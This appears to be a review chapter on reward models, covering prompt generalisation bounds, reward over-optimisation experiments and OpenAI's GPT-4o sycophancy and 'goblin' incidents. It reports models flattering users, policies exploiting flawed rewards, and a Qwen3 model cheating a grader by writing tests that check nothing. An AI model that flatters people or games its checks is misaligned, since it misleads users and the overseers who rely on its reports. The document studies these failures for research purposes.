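A prompt made of ordinary words has limited capacity to memorise its training examples. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound from this limit. The paper counts an example as a success if the model's loss on it is below a chosen threshold. For a judge that names the winner of a pair, a threshold of $\log 2$ means that the judge succeeds when it gives the right winner a probability of more than one half.

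Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $L$ the maximum length of the prompt in tokens and $T$ the size of the vocabulary. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the success rate on the training examples differs from the rate on the whole distribution by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8L\ln(T+1)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

for every prompt of that length or shorter. The proof relies on the number of possible prompts being finite, at most $(T+1)^L$. Any one prompt might look good on the sample by luck, but with enough examples it is unlikely that even one of them looks much better than it is.

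The examples must far outnumber the prompt's tokens. For a 50-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.69 with 10,000 examples, which is nearly useless. A simpler argument, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to each possible prompt, gives a bound of 0.17 with the same number of examples. Lowering this bound to 0.05 takes about 116,000 examples.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on length is unavoidable in the worst case. They construct a transformer and a distribution for which a long enough prompt triggers the right answers for one particular sample but fails on almost everything else. An ordinary language model need not behave like this, so a long rubric may still generalise well.

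The bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a judge uses a rubric that favors the longer answer, and this is right for 90% of the training pairs. The bound can guarantee a similar rate on new pairs from that distribution. If a policy then learns to pad its answers, the rule may be wrong for most of the new pairs, which wouldn't contradict the theorem. If half the pairs are of a kind absent from the training distribution and the rule is wrong for all of those, success falls from 90% to 45%. A short prompt might still hold up better under shift, but showing this would require a separate argument about the content of the rule and how the texts change.

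The bound also assumes one fixed prompt for all examples, so it applies to a rubric that a developer writes once, but not to *CDRRM* or ReVeR, which generate a new rubric for each request.

The bound based on counting possible prompts does not transfer directly to soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values. Counting only the values a computer can store makes the number finite, but still too large for the bound to be useful. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 65,536. For the 32 vectors that Janusko and colleagues trained on 9,615 replies, the Hoeffding version of the bound limits the error in the success rate to about 8.7. That error can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Yu and colleagues cite proofs that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorise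 any finite dataset. Gradient descent may well find soft prompts that generalise anyway, but the small number of vectors does not guarantee it.

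## Experiments that train a generator against the reward model

Theorems show how a policy can go wrong, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers optimise a policy against a reward model and then measure the policy's quality separately. Human readers judged the CARP stories, but they would cost too much in experiments that test dozens of policies, each at many points in training. Most studies therefore use a reference evaluator, which papers often call "gold".

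### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton developed the usual design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference evaluator, treating its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher score. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a policy against each one. The reference evaluator in such experiments is usually much larger than the models under test. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

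As optimisation went on, the small reward models' scores kept rising, while the reference evaluator's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reference score for each method. They set the score to zero at the start and measured the policy's distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

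Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which optimisation first improves quality, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. For best-of-n, the distance follows directly from the number of answers, because the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve runs as follows:

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Quality |
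|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. The first 16 answers bring nearly four fifths of the possible gain. A worse reward model, with $\beta = 0.4$, would halve the height of the peak and move it to about 12 answers.

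For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is more sensitive to changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, quality peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 lowers the peak to 1.36 and moves it to a divergence of 7.4. In the experiments, one value of $\alpha$ fit reward models of all sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, so the policy could move further before its quality declined.

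Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The evidence is weaker for the reinforcement-learning curve, which can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in quality therefore seems general, but more than one formula may describe it.

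### Size, data and the KL penalty

Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave better policies. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using 8,000 different ones helped a good deal. Gao and colleagues found a less regular pattern for data than for reward model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they gave no explicit law for the effect of data.

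A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner. This comparison covers only two policies.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the generator stop moving away from the starting model sooner, but did not improve quality at any given distance from it. Stopping training earlier would have had the same result. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

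They also asked why quality falls at all. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then choosing answers for their scores gives

$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Noise of this kind makes optimization less efficient but never lowers quality, so it cannot explain the observed decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to policy-induced shift. In their interpretation, noise lowers $\alpha$ and the shift produces $\beta$.

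This reading suggests collecting new labels as the policy changes. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal distances, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time, final quality rises by $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from the curve without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

### Static accuracy and downstream quality

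Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose one by its static accuracy. Four studies tested how well that works.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the reference evaluator for the other nine, giving 90 pairings. Their outcome measure is the gain in reference score from training a policy on the tested reward model, divided by the gain from training it on the reference evaluator itself. For example, if those gains were 1.5 and 2 points, the outcome would be 0.75. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

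Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. That should not happen if noise is the only problem. Under the assumptions of the noise formula, a reward model with static accuracy $a$ turns a fixed share of any gain in score into real quality, and the equations in Wen and colleagues' paper simplify to

$$\text{share} = \cos^2(180^\circ \times a)$$

The share is 0.21 at 65% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. In the experiments, one reference evaluator showed hardly any decline in quality, while another showed a decline for nearly every reward model, including some of similar accuracy. These results count against Gao and colleagues' earlier suspicion, for which they had only weak evidence, that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would resist optimisation equally well.

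*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine leading reward models by training a policy with each and having people judge the policies. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers built preference pairs from its scores and trained a copy of Llama on them with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days. Based on these votes, the best policy would beat the original Llama in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

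Scores on PPE, Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, reached a correlation of 0.77 with the users' ratings, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. However, with only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared a dozen measures across many categories, so some would correlate well with the ratings by chance.

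Mathematics offers a cleaner measure of quality because an answer is either right or wrong. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used it to study 14 published reward models. For each model, they plotted the reward model's score and the share of correct answers under best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the curve for correct answers, which is zero if the score tracks real quality throughout. This measure predicted the results of both best-of-n and PPO well, but computing it requires more than 500,000 answers per reward model.

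Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a fixed test that would give the same information but needed little computation, and tried 16 designs. Scores on a design like the mathematics part of RewardBench, which pairs a solution by a person with a wrong one by GPT-4, explained 3% of the variation in over-optimisation between reward models. Scores on a design with three right and three wrong answers, from a range of language models, explained 94%. One fault of the RewardBench design is that a reward model can pass by favouring a certain length or style. The human solutions average 219 tokens, whereas machine-written versions of them average 407.

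The test design that best predicted over-optimisation was not the best predictor of PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in over-optimisation but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. But with 14 reward models, a difference of nine percentage points could be chance. They also measured over-optimisation with best-of-n, so a test that predicts it perfectly may not predict PPO results as well.

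In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, using a harder successor to RewardBench that they built from mostly unpublished prompts. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 answers. The relationship mostly disappeared with PPO, which they ran for 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 gave policies of similar quality, provided that the reward model suited the policy.

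The policy's quality dropped sharply when it and the reward model started from different versions of Llama, even if the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark. Quality also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts rather than download the finished model.

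| | Reward models | Use | Measure of quality | Link with the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different shares of wrong labels | Best-of-n | Another of the ten | Rank correlation 0.75 |
| | The same 10 | PPO | Another of the ten | Rank correlation 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 leading models | DPO | Users' votes | Correlation 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 published models | PPO | Correct answers | Over 83% of variation explained (correlation about 0.91) |
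| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | Correlation 0.87 |
| | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | Flat above a minimum score |

### Why the correlations differ

Much of the disagreement about RewardBench comes from the range of reward models each study tested. Wen and colleagues used ten models whose training data ranged from clean to badly mislabelled, and almost any sensible test would put these roughly in order. Frick and colleagues chose models that all scored well on RewardBench, and the differences among top-scoring models are small. Static accuracy can therefore be good for finding bad reward models but poor for ranking decent ones, as the PPO runs in the RewardBench 2 study also show.

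The method of optimisation matters too, because best-of-n only chooses among the starting model's own answers, whereas PPO moves the policy towards text that no fixed test contains. Wen and colleagues found some sign of this difference in their test pairs. Accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones better predicted results for best-of-n, while accuracy at telling good answers from middling ones better predicted results for PPO. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO is closer to best-of-n in this respect, because the reward models labelled only answers that the original Llama had written.

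Reporting choices can also hide differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each PPO run, chosen over several settings. If performance declines after step 200 with one reward model but not with another, the two runs can still have equally good best checkpoints. This may explain some of the flatness in their PPO results.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) also suggests that benchmarks overlook calibration problems, and that this may weaken their link with downstream quality. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, however, expected calibration error had almost no correlation with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). Using five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome with PPO, from 0.64 to 0.67.

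### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

These studies mainly concern scalar reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) examines the same question for generative reward models in creative writing. It compares judges that write out their reasoning before naming the better of two stories with judges that name it immediately.

All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The reference evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge that gives a verdict without reasoning first. The researchers trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each labelled with the story that got more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the evaluator's verdicts,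 and the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO), which rewarded them for reaching the same verdicts.

The researchers then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO. The judge compared every pair of new stories in both orders, and the program discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of stories for the reference evaluator to compare. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

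The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but policies trained against the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The gaps below are the answer-only peak minus the reasoning peak.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
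| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the particular comparisons the reference evaluator made. Each row uses one training run per judge, and a second run might have given a different gap.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for other policies. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its reference rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end, training with an untrained reasoning judge of the same size had produced a better-rated policy.

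Further training may make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%. They suggest that because GRPO rewards only the final verdict, the judge may learn reasoning that works on the training stories but not on those the policy writes. They did not test this explanation, and one pair of checkpoints is weak evidence for a general rule.

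Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy to begin with. With a 4B-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the five best ratings averaged 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one. Across all 16 runs in the matched settings, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a rise of about 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy with a rise of 176.

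With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues did not see this with scalar reward models and PPO. Their larger policy covered less distance in the same number of training steps, so if anything it peaked later.

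Weakening DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped. With an answer-only judge, reducing the penalty strength from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak reference rating from below 400 to above 1,100. Those policies had apparently not yet reached the point where the reference evaluator's ratings start to fall.

The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. An answer-only judge trained with GRPO, or a reasoning judge trained by imitation alone and used to train policies in the same way, would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method.

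### What a reference evaluator can miss

A more serious doubt is that the reference evaluator in this experiment resembles the answer-only judges, which won. Like them, it is a Qwen3 model trained by imitation to output only an answer. If it shares their mistakes, it will overrate the policies trained with them.

Suppose, for example, that true quality has a variance of 1 and that two equally accurate judges each add errors with a variance of 1. Half of judge A's error variance comes from a bias it shares with the reference evaluator, such as favoring grand opening sentences. Judge B shares no errors with the reference evaluator. By the noise formula, training that raises either judge's score by 2 points raises true quality by 1. With judge A, the shared bias contributes another 0.5 points, which the reference evaluator counts as quality. The reference evaluator therefore measures a gain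 of 1.5 for A's policy and 1.0 for B's, although the two policies are equally good.

Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used a different rubric. It compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy in two settings, with 40 prompts each. The answer-only policies won 42 of the 80 comparisons, 17 with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 with the 14-billion-parameter ones. The 95% interval for their win rate runs from 42% to 63%, so the check doesn't show which kind of policy is better.

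The second judge's results are more informative about the size of the advantage. The reference ratings in these two settings differ by 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, or 60 wins in 80 overall. The upper end of the second judge's interval is only about 50 wins. Elo ratings do not predict individual match-ups exactly, and the second judge used different criteria, but much of the measured gap seems to reflect the reference evaluator's own preferences. The second judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it provides little independent evidence.

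Both kinds of policy also became more repetitive, which is another reason for caution. In the setting where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the answer-only policy had the higher rate of duplicate lines, and 94% of the stories it wrote at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this. The line may be a good opening, and each story may deserve its win, but a reader who asked for ten stories would soon notice the repetition.

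The reference evaluator's 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on stories by people, so it does not settle the matter either. In the experiment, the evaluator rated stories by a policy that had moved away from its starting point over hundreds of training steps. The smaller judges faced the same policy-induced shift, and nobody measured the reference evaluator's accuracy under it. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of the models they started from when they rate unfamiliar text. If so, the reference evaluator and the answer-only judges might drift in the same direction and continue to agree. They propose comparing the reference evaluator with the model it was fine-tuned from, on stories from early and late in the policy's training, but have not done so.

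Earlier experiments have the same weakness to different degrees. In the reWordBench study, the judge of the generated text had also written the paraphrases used in training, and in one of the BSR experiments, the model that supplied the training labels also scored the policy. Gao and colleagues define quality as their reference evaluator's score, so the evaluator cannot be wrong within their experiment, but one of their examples shows that it can favor a worse answer. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small reward model chose "A sponge", which the reference evaluator scored 0.48. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which scored 0.55 and therefore counts as better than the sponge in this experiment.

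A reference evaluator from another model family, trained on other data, would share fewer errors with the reward model, though probably still some. Human judges share no weights with the reward model, but they can share its biases because it learned from people like them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so failures in the two will tend to coincide. If annotators and the people who later judge the policy both reward confident answers without checking them, the policy can become confidently wrong and still pass. Kim and colleagues avoid this weakness by using mathematics problems with known answers, but stories have no such answer key.

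## Observations from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has twice published an account tracing a change in a released model's text to a reward. In 2025 it withdrew an update that flattered users, and in 2026 it explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. Both cases involve far more users than any experiment, but OpenAI was investigating its own work and chose what to publish.

### An update that flattered its users

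On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one mild example, a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

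OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals at once, covering for example whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding flattery in check.

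An invented example shows how this can happen without any single signal changing. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.7\,w > 0.4\,(1-w)$$

which means any $w$ above about 0.36. At 0.3 the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69, and at 0.4 it loses by 0.68 to 0.72. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

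OpenAI mentions only "reward signals" and never identifies a learned reward model. It probably used one, because users have not clicked on the new answers that the policy writes during training, so something has to predict whether they would. That predictor may have been quite accurate, since people do tend to approve of flattery. If so, the problem was OpenAI's choice of what to predict, and a reward model that held up better under distribution shift would still have rewarded flattery.

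### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because the new reward signal had trained the model to win much the same kind of approval that the test measured. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and product usage. The human users who served as evaluators in this test had the same weakness as any reference evaluator that shares a reward model's biases.

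Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a second way the update could have become flattering. Engineers had made many versions of it and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. This selection resembles best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of answers and users in place of the reward model. OpenAI may therefore have favoured flattery both in training and when choosing which model to release.

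The newspaper's account also differs from OpenAI's on two points. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but that version, from late March, was sycophantic too, though less so than the one withdrawn. Chief executive Sam Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering.

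OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert spot checks and to test some models on volunteers first. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also changed the reward for its next main model, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

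These two measurements agree fairly well, which is encouraging because the second comes from real conversations. But OpenAI does not explain how much the grader used in the tests differed from the one used in training. If they were the same, the policy might have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that grader detects.

### Where the goblins came from

In the second case, users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of these creatures became much more common.

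ChatGPT let users pick a personality. The system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) for one option, "Nerdy", called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI then took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. The company again writes of a "reward signal" without specifying whether it was a scalar reward model, an LLM judge with a rubric or something else. Playfulness is hard to measure with a fixed rule, so some kind of model probably gave the scores.

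The audit does not establish whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness OpenAI wanted, since an answer that mentions goblins is likely to be more playful in other ways too. Training would make the word more common in either case. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

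A modest score advantage for mentioning goblins would have been enough to make the mentions much more common. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from one of OpenAI's charts, that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to about 40 times the earlier level. If the Nerdy reward caused the whole rise and the policy had reached the exponentially tilted optimum, the required advantage is $\tau \ln 40$, or about $3.7\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. With $\tau = 0.1$, that is 0.37 points.

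### How the habit left its personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so a scoring error alone cannot explain goblins in other conversations. The company describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The policy uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
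4. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to use the word.

The fourth step matters most for the spread. A model trained to imitate an answer picks up its verbal habits along with its good qualities, even without a reward. If the example no longer carries the Nerdy prompt, the model also learns to use the word in ordinary conversation. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

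The habit may also have spread directly, because one set of weights produces all the personalities. When OpenAI tracked mentions over training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. But in the released models, the change varied widely by personality. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, according to the chart that PC Gamer describes, mentions rose by 737% for "Quirky", 265% for "Friendly" and 64% for the default, and fell for "Efficient" and "Professional". Other changes between the two releases may explain the difference. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused answers.

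In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped because users no longer triggered the prompt that produced them most often. For future training, the company removed the faulty reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use. OpenAI therefore told GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, to avoid goblins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. That instruction suppresses the habit only in Codex and does not change the model's weights.

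### Experiments with the missing controls

The goblin case prompted a set of controlled experiments. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small language models to use the word "goblin" under one system prompt and counted how often it appeared under others. They used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, so the experiments test how a habit spreads.

How far a learned habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt instead left a gap of 61.9 percentage points in one experiment, so the habit stayed mostly under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to how close a prompt's hidden vectors are to those of the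 default, which has no system prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, greater distance was associated with less spread (an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama).

By this account, a habit learned under a prompt as unusual as Nerdy should not have spread much by itself. That makes the reused answers a more plausible route, though small models trained by imitation are weak evidence about ChatGPT. Teaching a model about goblins with no system prompt also made habits it later learned under other prompts spread more widely, which supports the same explanation. This happened even with sycophancy, an unrelated habit, where the gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

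In another experiment, which did use a reward, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on programming problems, under a prompt that described it as a programmer. The grader was flawed because it accepted a test function that the model wrote itself, even if the function tested nothing. Because the flaw was in a program rather than a learned reward model, it is easy to tell when the policy was cheating.

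Their remedy, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model under the default prompt $s_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

The usual KL penalty penalizes changes under the training prompt, where the policy is supposed to change. Here the policy can change freely under that prompt as long as it behaves as before without the prompt. All figures in the table are percentages.

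| | Correct, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy cheated just as readily under a prompt that forbade cheating, although training had never rewarded cheating under that prompt. The new penalty stopped this and kept most of the gain in accuracy. However, accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the new penalty's advantage over the usual one is less certain than the fall in cheating.

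Cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, which is slightly surprising because the new penalty does not apply there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely found the trick, so the reward had little to reinforce. In the goblin experiments, where every training example demonstrated the habit, the penalty reduced it only under other prompts. Llama's rate under those prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A penalty like this might have confined OpenAI's goblin habit to the Nerdy personality, but it would not have corrected the Nerdy reward.

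### What evidence from deployment can establish

Releasing a model reveals habits that ordinary tests are too small to catch. If a habit appears in one answer in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, whereas a million real answers will contain about 100 examples. Users also ask for things that test designers do not think of, and they can object to habits that no benchmark measures.

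The cause is harder to establish because OpenAI did not train, for comparison, a GPT-4o without the thumbs signal or a GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy reward. The evidence is stronger for the goblin account, because OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same task and tracked the word through training. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes "may have played a part", but published no experiment that removed them one at a time.

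Neither case shows over-optimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no curve of the reward against an independent measure of quality. Policy-induced shift may have made the reward less accurate as training went on, but OpenAI gives no figures for its accuracy on early and late answers. The cases also give little evidence of how common such failures are. People noticed the goblins because the word is odd, and the flattery because it was excessive, but they might never complain about answers that a reward had made slightly too confident.

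Outsiders can confirm a chatbot's odd behavior more easily than its cause. Traffic on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also showed the rise in creature words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of tests with simple prompts. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The post treated this as evidence against a cause in preference training, but OpenAI's explanation pointed to preference training. The goblins had mostly appeared in metaphors, and a model asked for a single word has no chance to write one.
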